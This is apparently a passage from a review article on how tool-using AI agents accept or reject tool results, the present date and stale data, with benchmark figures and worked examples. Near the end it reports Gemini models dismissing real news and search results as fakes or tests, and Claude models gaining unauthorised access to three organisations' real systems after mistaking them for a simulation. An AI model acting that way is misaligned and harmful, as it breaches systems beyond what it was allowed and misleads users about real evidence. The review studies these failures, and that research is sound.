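| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

In most failures, the model skipped the tool call. Only Llama-3.1-8B ignored results more often than it skipped calls. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B had similar overall scores, but GPT-5.4 mini ignored results about eight times as often. The two Llama models called tools on most control tasks, where an unnecessary call counts as a failure whatever the answer is. Llama-3.1-70B passed 8.9% of these tasks, compared with 98.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, but its explanations were not necessarily wrong.

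Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, never made a tool call that ran. Some of their answers still gave plausible values and named a tool as their source. The benchmark labels these answers as skipped calls, but a user would see what looks like a sourced figure.

The Result-Ignore label also covers empty and generic answers, so it doesn't show that a model judged the result false. The finance prompt stated that "the tool return is ground truth" and required models to report it even if it contradicted their memory. Models could not make a second call to check, and a model that withheld an odd share price because it seemed wrong would have failed the task. The low rates therefore mainly show that models follow an instruction to trust tools.

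Models ignored results most often in finance. By the rule-based labels, the median rate, excluding the Llama models, was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use remembered prices and ratios instead of the tool's figures. However, the rule-based program can mistake a faithful paraphrase for an ignored result, and the three raters agreed least in finance.

### When reasoning overrules a correct output

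Rejection is easier to see in models that write out their reasoning. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems with Python. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y=\frac{1}{2}x^2-9$. Its code printed the right answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

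In one study, a language model audited more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model that wrote the solution went with its reasoning. A further analysis covered four models on four datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output.

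These figures are shares of wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model rejects a correct output. If a model solves 80% of its problems, 15% of its errors is only 3% of all problems. Some doubt is reasonable, because the model wrote the code and may have made mistakes. The prompt for one group of models also described the output as "only auxiliary" and let the model decide whether to believe it.

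To correct the problem, Xu and colleagues calculate how confident the model was while writing the code. For a block of $n$ tokens, the confidence is the geometric mean

$$\mathcal C=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\max p(c_i)$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position $i$. If $\mathcal C$ is at least 0.96, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. A block of 100 tokens with 90 at probability 1 and ten at 0.6 scores 0.95, so the model would reconsider.

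Using a threshold on the model's confidence in its own code to decide whether it should trust the output raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. It also reduced the share of errors that came from ignoring correct outputs. Accuracy was lower when the threshold was so low that the model trusted everything or so high that it doubted everything. The gain therefore comes from distinguishing good code from bad, rather than from a general increase in trust. But the confidence score covers only the model's own code, so it can't detect a fault in an outside database.

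### Memory against context

Most research on rejected evidence uses a simpler setting than an agent with tools. Researchers create a context-memory conflict by putting a passage in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training, then check which of the two the model repeats. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to tools and lists outdated results, false results and misuse of the tool among the causes of conflict.

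Early findings on whether models follow passages that conflict with their remembered answers seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when a passage had one name swapped for another. Xie and colleagues later found that models followed fluent, coherent false passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

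Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models accept wrong documents and how often they reject correct ones. They asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug dosages, sports records and news, first without a document and then with one. They also altered the answers in the documents, from slightly to absurdly. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model followed the document 31.3% (Claude Opus) to 62.6% (GPT-3.5) of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, the model kept its own answer only 4.1% to 7.4% of the time. Models of that period were therefore much more likely to trust a wrong document than to reject a correct one.

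The models followed the document less often when their prior was stronger. Wu and colleagues measured the prior's strength by the probability the model gave its original answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability made the model about 4.5 points less likely to follow the document in the most sensitive domain and about one point less likely in the least sensitive.

Models were also more likely to reject implausible values. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 30 mg and an altered one that gave 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. This protects the model from gross errors, but it can also make a model reject a true value that looks implausible, such as zero stock for an item that normally has 300 units,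 or a web page date after the model's training cutoff.

### Newer models and agents

Newer models still give up correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' smaller search test, four leading models each abandoned 33.3% to 40.0% of the answers they had got right without a tool when the search results were corrupted. The least susceptible model in *ClashEval* abandoned correct answers at about the same rate, although the questions and corruptions were different.

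A model's prior may also be weaker than its consistent answers suggest. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 of its attempts. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8% when the team added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The model's answers to related questions were a better indication of how well it would resist. The team ranked such facts by how reliably the model knew related ones, such as the rest of a mathematician's career for a question about one post he held. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 17.6 points for the top 35% of facts and 28.8 points for the bottom 35%.

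Findings from studies that put passages in a prompt don't always apply to agents. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same corrupted content either as a tool result or as information from the user. The presentation made little difference for search results, where the models adopted 75.4% of the corrupted content when it came as a tool result and 77.4% when it came from the user. For calculations, they adopted 40.2% of the corrupted outputs from a tool but only 1.8% of those from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so labeling the content as a tool result may not be the only cause of the gap.

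Researchers rarely ask a model directly whether it believes its input. One exception is *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), in which models classified data about Czech and Slovak topics as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The models also wrote texts from such data, and the texts based on counterfactual data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different judge model, the effect was three to four times as large, which is still small. Disbelief seems to do little harm when the task is just to report data.

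### Why the two errors trade off

An agent deciding whether to reject a result can err by accepting a wrong one (a miss) or rejecting a correct one (a false alarm). Suppose the agent gives each result a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it catches more wrong results, but it also rejects more correct ones unless the scores separate the two perfectly.

The table uses invented rates for illustration. Each agent receives 1,000 stock counts, of which 50 are wrong. The warned agent is the trusting agent with a prompt to be suspicious, and the informed agent can compare each count with sales and deliveries.

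| | Trusting agent | Warned agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts rejected (hits) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Wrong counts accepted (misses) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct counts rejected (false alarms) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 152 of 950 (16%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Total errors | 59 | 172 | 39 |

The warning triples the hits but also nearly triples the total errors. A test with only wrong counts would show the hit rate rising from 20% to 60%, but not the increase in total errors. The warned and informed agents would also score the same on such a test.

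Signal detection theory, a standard account of such decisions, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. It measures ability by

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The trusting agent has a $d'$ of 1.21, the warned agent 1.25 and the informed agent 2.31. So the warning mostly moved the threshold, while the sales records improved the agent's ability to tell wrong counts from right ones.

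The better threshold depends on how often the tool is wrong. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the warned agent does better than the trusting one only when more than about 26% of counts are wrong. If 5% are wrong, as in the table, the warning is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is possible in a shop, where a false alarm may lead to a two-minute recount and a miss to an unwanted order. Kraishan's agents raised doubts in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so false alarms are not rare.

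*ClashEval* shows the same trade-off with real models. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce over-trust by comparing the probabilities of the model's answers before and after it read the document. If the first answer's probability ranked higher among answers given without a document than the second's ranked among answers given with one, the program restored the first answer. The rates below are twice the published ones, because the published figures appear to be shares of a pool split evenly between the two kinds of conflict.

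| Model | Followed a wrong document, before and after | Kept a wrong answer, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8%, 21.4% | 4.2%, 17.0% | 61.5%, 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6%, 22.0% | 5.6%, 29.4% | 53.9%, 70.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.8%, 22.2% | 4.2%, 37.6% | 50.0%, 64.9% |

The correction does more than make GPT-4o keep its original answers more often. Restoring those answers at random, until GPT-4o kept as many wrong ones as it did with the correction, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. But the improvement in accuracy depends on how often the document is wrong, which here was in half of the conflicts. Counting only the two errors in the table, the correction helps GPT-4o if the document is wrong in more than about 25% of conflicts, and helps Llama 3 only above about 52%. A shop with a good database would probably be below both figures, so the correction would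 make both models less accurate there.

The method in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has a parameter for how far to trust the context over the model's memory. On questions where the context contained a wrong fact, the method improved Qwen's results by 76 to 96 points over a model that simply read the context. When the context was current but the model's memory was out of date, the method sometimes favored the memory. The paper recommends setting the trust in the context to at least 0.9 for such cases.

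### Interventions measured on both errors

Prompting a model to check evidence can make both errors worse. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models 3,629 questions about dated events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that didn't contain the answer. The baseline prompt let the models use the passage and their own knowledge. The Verify prompt told them to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows some results, in percent, for events before and after the models' training cutoffs.

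| Events | Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with true passage, baseline | Correct with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| Before cutoff | o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| After cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| After cutoff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 56.0 |
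| After cutoff | Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 62.5 |

On questions from before the cutoff, all five models tested did worse on both measures with the Verify prompt. When asked which caucus two members of Congress tried to form in 2021, o4-mini answered correctly under the baseline prompt whether the passage it was given was true or false. Under Verify, it repeated the false name from the false passage and abstained when given the true one. Verify's instruction to answer only from the passage explains much of this, because it stops a model from using what it already knows.

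On questions from after the cutoff, where the models knew few of the answers, Claude and Llama showed the usual trade-off, adopting fewer false answers but also rejecting more true passages. Claude stopped following a false passage in 247 answers, of which 243 became abstentions and only four became correct.

Lai and Huang tested the effect of each of the prompt's two parts on 902 of the later questions. Giving the passage priority without a check made models adopt more false answers, and adding the check then reduced this in all five models compared. A different prompt warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct pre-cutoff answers that Verify had displaced, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point. The restored answers mostly reverse the damage from Verify, so they aren't evidence of a large gain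 over the baseline.

Yang and colleagues also used a prompt called VERIFY, but theirs told agents to resolve conflicts with further tool calls. They compared it with a prompt called COMPARE, which told agents to weigh results against their prior knowledge and the constraints of the task. Averaged over six models, the results in percent were:

| Tool | Measure | No added prompt | COMPARE | VERIFY |
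|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Corrupted answer adopted | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Search | Accuracy with correct results | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Sub-agent | Corrupted claim adopted | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy with correct results | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| Code executor | Corrupted number adopted | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| Code executor | Accuracy with correct results | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

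The sub-agent is another language model that summarises documents for the agent. COMPARE caught more corruption in searches and summaries, but it lowered accuracy when the results were correct. VERIFY caught less corruption but kept that accuracy. With summaries, VERIFY improved both measures, although the 1.8-point gain with correct results is small enough to be chance. Further calls can help an agent distinguish good results from bad because they may bring new evidence, which the agent can't get by rereading the same result with suspicion.

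Reliability labels on search results had little effect on whether agents adopted a corrupted answer. Agents adopted it 71.5% of the time when the label gave a reliability of 0.10, and 73.7% when it gave 0.95. Under Bayes' rule, a difference that large in reliability should usually change the answer. Only corrupted results had labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label giving low reliability would make agents reject correct ones.

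Training did not solve the problem either. Direct preference optimisation trained models to prefer the response in each pair that resisted a corrupted result. This reduced adoption of corrupted results in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy with correct results fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points. After training on examples that included successful resistance, GPT-OSS-20B adopted corrupted results 78.6% of the time, up from 68.8%, and its accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%.

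Models may already contain the information they need to tell correct tool results from corrupted ones. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three models just after a code executor returned a number. It separated correct outputs from corrupted ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000, even though the models often repeated the corrupted numbers. Shifting the activations slightly towards the pattern for corrupted outputs made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer corrupted numbers and answer more accurately, while its accuracy with correct outputs stayed about the same. The other two models did not gain as much accuracy, and the strongest shift made all three less accurate when the outputs were correct.

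## Training cutoffs and the present date

An agent can also reject a correct result because it is wrong about the current date. Suppose the shop's agent runs on a model whose training data ends in January 2025. In May 2026, it searches for a kettle and finds a review of one that went on sale in March 2026. If the agent assumes that it is still early 2025, the release date will appear to be in the future, and the agent may conclude that the page is fake.

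### Why the present is later than the cutoff

Training text contains almost nothing about events after the cutoff, so a model can't learn from it how much time has passed since then. After the cutoff, the developer still has to finish training and testing the model, and customers then use it for a year or more. According to dates collected in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), the time from the developer's stated cutoff to release was three months for Grok-3, four for Claude Sonnet 4, ten for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and twelve for Llama 3.3 70B.

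If a developer releases a model $L$ months after its cutoff and people use it evenly for $U$ months, the average date of use is $L+U/2$ months after the cutoff. With a delay of 6 months and 18 months of use, the average is 15 months. Heavier use in the early months would make the average earlier, but never earlier than the release. Without any other information about the date, a model should therefore guess that its cutoff was about a year ago.

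This guess affects how the agent weighs a surprising result. Suppose half of the agent's searches would return such a review if March 2026 has passed, and 2% would if it has not, because someone has faked the page or is running a test. If the agent initially puts the probability that March 2026 has passed at 1%, finding the review raises it to 20%, and the agent still treats the review as probably fake. If it starts at 60%, finding the review raises it to 97%.

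More evidence may not correct the first model. If it treats the review as part of a staged test, it can treat ten more pages from 2026 the same way.

A model that assumes no time has passed may also fail to search for newer information. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Its answer cited older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the level was now the European Union's limit under rules from February 2024, or that the model's information might be out of date.

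### Why models place their own cutoff too early

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so a model's training data covers the last months before the cutoff only thinly. For illustration, suppose that half of all text about an event appears within a year, half of the rest in the next year, and so on. Data collected at the end of 2024 would then contain 75% of the eventual text about an event two years earlier, but only 6% of the text about an event one month earlier. A model that estimates its cutoff from when its knowledge becomes thin would therefore guess too early a date.

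The open model OLMo2 shows how far its training text lags behind its cutoff. Its data runs to 2023, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that the years mentioned most often in its two stages of pre-training were 2008 and 2010. (Pre-training is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

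The two errors add up. If a model places its training cutoff a year too early and assumes that no time has passed since, then a year after the actual cutoff its estimate of the present date will be two years behind.

### Stated and measured cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues measured cutoffs by asking models about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions. They selected 1,713 of these, about seven for each week, whose answers were hard to predict before the event. A typical question asks for the date the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and the researchers then used an algorithm to find dates when the average score changed abruptly.

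The table compares these measured boundaries with the cutoffs that developers state and those that the models give when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
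| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, when its score fell and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. The timing of this change agrees with the developer's cutoff date, but the cutoff the model gives is about a year too early. Of the 34 models with a measured boundary, 20 gave a cutoff at least two months before their last boundary, and nine gave a later one.

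Thin coverage probably explains only part of this. GPT-OSS-120B, its smaller version and OpenChat 3.5 all answered September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5. They may have picked up the date from ChatGPT's answers in their training data. The four Llama models each gave the exact date their developer states, which is later than the measured boundary. A model's answer about its cutoff may therefore be a learned phrase rather than an estimate of what it knows.

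The measured boundaries are also hard to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two boundaries may have been trained in separate phases, but at least 13 models from nine developers have a boundary in February 2023. That looks more like a change in the questions, or in web data that the developers share, than 13 separate training decisions.

A model's knowledge also ends at different dates for different subjects. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, more than two years before its measured cutoff for news, but its self-reported knowledge of these economic facts extended to early 2023.

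GPT-5 made the opposite error and understated its knowledge. It got 76% of the facts right, against about 27% for guessing, but labeled only 38% as known. (The 76% excludes facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.) Even among the facts it labeled as unknown, it got 61% right.

### Real results taken for fiction

The best-known cases of a model misjudging the date involve Google's Gemini models. These cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

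In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed 2025 dates in its input to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about an argument he had with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model kept denying that it was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes, accused him of making them with AI, and cited details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and agreed that he was right.

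The model started with the wrong date. Until it had a tool to check, its only evidence of the correct date was the user's word and files that the user could have forged. Once it had the tool, it accepted the tool's result. Karpathy also suspected that he had an early version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

A correct date in the system prompt did not prevent the problem in a case Alice Blair described that same month in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. She asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's summarised reasoning treated that as a fictional future and doubted that GPT-5 existed. The model then returned ordinary editing suggestions, with no sign that it considered the newsletter fiction. Blair suspects that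 training on many kinds of test taught the model to expect tests.

In February 2026, another user published excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in which the doubts extended to real search results. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning treated 2026 news results as satire or an alternate reality. In a second case, it treated mentions of newer language models in the search results as speculation. In a third, it concluded that the results were simulated and counted the correct date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested.

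The user chose these questions to provoke the problem, and found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The main problem was the time and text the model spent working out which hypothetical it was in, which someone reading only the answers would not have noticed.

Confusion about the date does more visible harm in other tasks. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a coding agent that offered to add references to a website. None of the links worked, and the agent then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current links.

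An agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones may also act on them less carefully. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations*, the models mistook these systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Qazinform reports that one of them treated the displayed year, 2026, as evidence for this.

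### Two versions of the current year

Blair's case suggests that a model can have the right date in its prompt and still reason as if the date were earlier. Van Adrichem and colleagues investigated why, using two measures of the year a model treats as current.

The first method is to ask the model for the current year in ten prompts and average its answers, which gives the stated year. One prompt is a request for a story about the current year that begins with the year.

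The second uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was" or "were", and after "In 2040 there" it predicts "will", "is" or "are". The tense year is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past ones. Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the tense year differed from the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight of them and too late for one, as expected from thin coverage.

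A model learns the tense year in pre-training, but its stated year settles only in supervised fine-tuning, when developers train it on example requests and answers. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo2 model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time.

The tense a model predicts and the year it states also depend on different mechanisms inside the model. In the larger OLMo2 model, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the activations, at the last token of the year in the prompt, that controls the tense. When they replaced its value with the value from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense changed to suit that year. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. The parts of the model that influenced that answer varied with the wording of the question, and the most influential position was often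 the first word, even when it had nothing to do with time.

The team then tried to move both years at once by putting "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt. They tested 351 targets from 1900 to 2250. The smaller OLMo2 model, after fine-tuning on examples with the year in the system prompt, stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its tense year matched only 1.7% of the time. The results for some other models, in percent of targets matched exactly, were:

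| Model | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100.0 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 53.3 |

The range of targets makes the failure look worse than it would be for an agent in normal use. The smaller OLMo2 model's tense year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets, and it matched about six. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2029, the tense year was also 2029. A deployed agent needs a shift of only one or two years, and the overall rates are weak evidence of whether a model can make one.

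The experiment also didn't test whether a model with an early tense year rejects recent news. The result is consistent with Blair's experience, but doesn't prove that the two have the same cause.

### Remedies

Stating the date in the prompt is the simplest remedy, and it helps with tasks such as working out how old a price list is. With the date in the prompt, a version of the smaller OLMo2 model without special training for this stated the right year for 50.7% of targets, compared with 94.6% for the version with that training. Several larger models reached 100%.

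Telling a model the date does not determine how it uses its knowledge. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a past date just before the outcome it had to predict. The share of outcomes it labeled as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, so it was still using knowledge from after the stated date. An instruction to assume a later date may work differently, because the model then has to accept new information instead of ignoring what it knows.

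An agent can also get the date from a clock tool, which stays current even when developers forget to update the system prompt or a task runs past midnight. But a model that distrusts the date in its prompt can distrust a clock for the same reasons. Gemini's reasoning in the February excerpts included the possibility that the system clock was wrong. Neither van Adrichem and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested a clock tool.

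A third option is to tell the model what the date implies. The shop's prompt could include the facts that the training data ends around January 2025, that today is 14 May 2026, and that search results will describe about 16 months of unfamiliar events. This directly addresses the agent's mistake of treating an unfamiliar product or office-holder as evidence of fraud.

The instruction should cover only dates and unfamiliar names, because a general instruction to accept surprising news would also make false news more convincing. Lai and Huang found that models already accept false passages about events after their cutoffs too readily. An agent should not reject the kettle review for being from 2026, but it should still doubt any claim in the review that the kettle boils water in two seconds.

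Training can change the tense year as well as the stated year, within limits. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of the smaller OLMo2 model on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. In all eight copies, the stated year came within a year of the target. The tense year moved to 2029 for a target of 2029 and to 2040 for a target of 2041, but it stayed at 2022 for a target of 2223 and at 2020 for all four targets before 2020.

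Directly editing a small part of the model's weights was more precise but changed only one of the two years at a time. Edits aimed at the tense year brought it within six years of every target and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year matched every target exactly and left the tense year between 2020 and 2023.

Further pre-training on different text also moves the tense year. During the second stage of OLMo2's pre-training, which used a smaller and more carefully selected set of text, the smaller model's tense year rose from 2021 to 2023 and the larger model's from 2022 to 2024. Developers could repeat this with newer text, but each update has its own cutoff, so the agent will again be out of date by the time the shop uses it.

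## Stale results

Tool results go out of date, just as a model's knowledge does. Suppose a supplier charges $30 for a kettle on Monday and raises the price to $34 on Tuesday. If a service recorded the price on Monday and returns $30 on Wednesday, it has stored and delivered that figure correctly, so no component reports an error.

### Where old values survive

An old value can survive wherever a system keeps a copy of something that changes.

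- A cache keeps recent results to avoid asking the source again, and usually discards each one after a fixed time to live (TTL). According to *ToolCaching* (2026), an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks and a sensor reading for seconds, so one TTL can't suit every tool.
- A search index holds each page as it was when the crawler last visited.
- A precomputed table, such as total sales per product, stays the same until something repeats the calculation.
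- An agent's saved memory and instruction files hold notes from earlier work.
- The agent's context holds everything it has read during the task, including files that somebody has since edited.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents worked on projects whose instruction file no longer matched the code. Without the paper's one-sentence remedy, 90.1% of their 720 choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. One agent noticed the conflict and concluded that the code was at fault. The agents' preference for the file is partly obedience, since an instruction file contains orders as well as information.

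*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) studies files that change after the agent reads them. In the paper's example, an agent reads that orders of $100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to $50, and the agent tells a customer that a $60 order doesn't qualify. Formally, an observation $o_i$ of a resource $R$ is stale at a later step $j$ if it is still in the context and $o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R)$, where $\mathrm{read}_j(R)$ is what the agent would get by reading $R$ again at step $j$.

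In one test, researchers asked three models 40 questions about files that contained a false fact, and corrected each file just after the agent had read it. With no notice of the change, the models answered 37.5% to 60% of the questions correctly. An alert that the file had changed raised this to between 57.5% and 77.5%. The researchers checked what happened after the alert for one model, GLM 5.2, which was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. All three models answered every question correctly when a program called Concord updated the old text in the context or made the model reread the file. Concord doesn't revise plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old text, and the test didn't measure how often files change just after an agent reads them.

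Agents do reread files without such help, but rereading takes up context. In *CORVUS* (2026), 26% of a coding agent's 3,207 file reads were duplicates, and each duplicate added another full copy of the file to the context.

### Three different times

A stored price has three times attached to it: the period when the price held, the moment a system stored it, and the moment the agent fetched it. For example:

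| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The kettle's price becomes $30. |
| 2 May | A search service stores the supplier's page. |
| 4 May | The price rises to $34. |
| 6 May | The agent queries the search service and gets $30. |

An agent queries a service for a supplier's price and receives a copy that the service stored four days ago. The supplier changed the price two days ago, so the result is wrong even though the agent fetched it only seconds ago. An agent that records only the fetch time will treat the price as current. Repeating the query updates the fetch time, but the price stays wrong until the service visits the supplier's page again.

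The time a copy was stored doesn't prove whether it is correct either. A copy made on 6 May would still show $30 if the supplier forgot to update its own page, and the copy from 2 May would be correct if the price had never changed.

### Separating stale data from bad reasoning

An agent's wrong answer may come from old data or from a mistake by the model. Most benchmarks can't distinguish the two because their data never changes. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tests agents on a fictional company whose data changes over time. A program simulates hiring, price changes and the reassignment of software licences day by day, and records every change in a ledger. The agent queries databases and documents generated from the ledger, often through a cache. The benchmark can compute the correct answers for any date directly from the ledger.

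The evaluation computes two correct answers for each question, one for the time of the question and one for the effective retrieval time, when the cache last refreshed the data that the agent used. An answer that matches only the earlier one is a freshness error, and an answer that matches neither is a reasoning error. For example, if the price of a kettle has risen from $30 to $34 since that refresh, a shop's agent that says 20 kettles cost $600 has made a freshness error. If it says $500, it has made a reasoning error.

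The method can misclassify answers that combine data of different ages. When an answer uses several items, the benchmark takes the oldest refresh time among them. If an agent correctly multiplies last week's price by today's quantity, the total may never have been right on any date, and the benchmark then counts it as a reasoning error.

In the main experiment, the cache refreshed user status and licence assignments every day, prices every seven days and contract terms every thirty days. The team also ran the system without refreshes. The table gives the number of freshness errors in 180 questions.

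| | Cache built 1 day earlier | Cache built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refreshes on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refreshes off | 7 | 45 |

With refreshes on, the age of the cache hardly mattered, because the system had replaced most of its contents since building it. User status, for example, was at most a day old in both columns. Staleness depends on the time since the last refresh, which equals the age of the cache only if it has never been refreshed.

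The rate of change matters as well. Of the 45 errors, 20 involved prices, 15 user status and 10 licence assignments. None involved contract terms, which were just as old but rarely changed. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick conclude that exposure to stale data depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, so an item that changes daily shouldn't be on a weekly refresh schedule.

Turning off refreshes lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 36.7%, which is 51 more wrong answers. Freshness errors account for 41 of these, having risen from 4 to 45, too large an increase to be chance. The other ten count as reasoning errors, though some may be answers that mixed old and current data. The difference between 7 and 4 errors could easily be chance. The experiment used only one model and synthetic data.

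### Why similarity search returns old facts

An agent with a long memory may store several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) contains 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, and uses 468 of them for testing. A standard retriever that searched all the stored statements ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of questions and the current one first for 46.4%.

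Such a retriever turns each text into a vector and returns the stored texts whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. Suppose the memory holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question is which team Sagan plays for now. The statements differ only in the team, which the question doesn't mention, and the retriever doesn't use the date because the memory stores it separately from the text. The ranking therefore depends on incidental features of the team names. About 90% of the test facts had exactly two versions, so the retriever chose the current one about half the time.

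*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found a similar problem with facts about changing software. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. The rate was lowest for version numbers, where the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

The obvious fix is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. Another is to overwrite the old statement when a new version arrives. Murshed measured how often each method ranked the current version first, and how often two models answered correctly from the five best matches without seeing the dates. The results in percent were:

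| Method | Current version first | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Newer of two best matches first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 |
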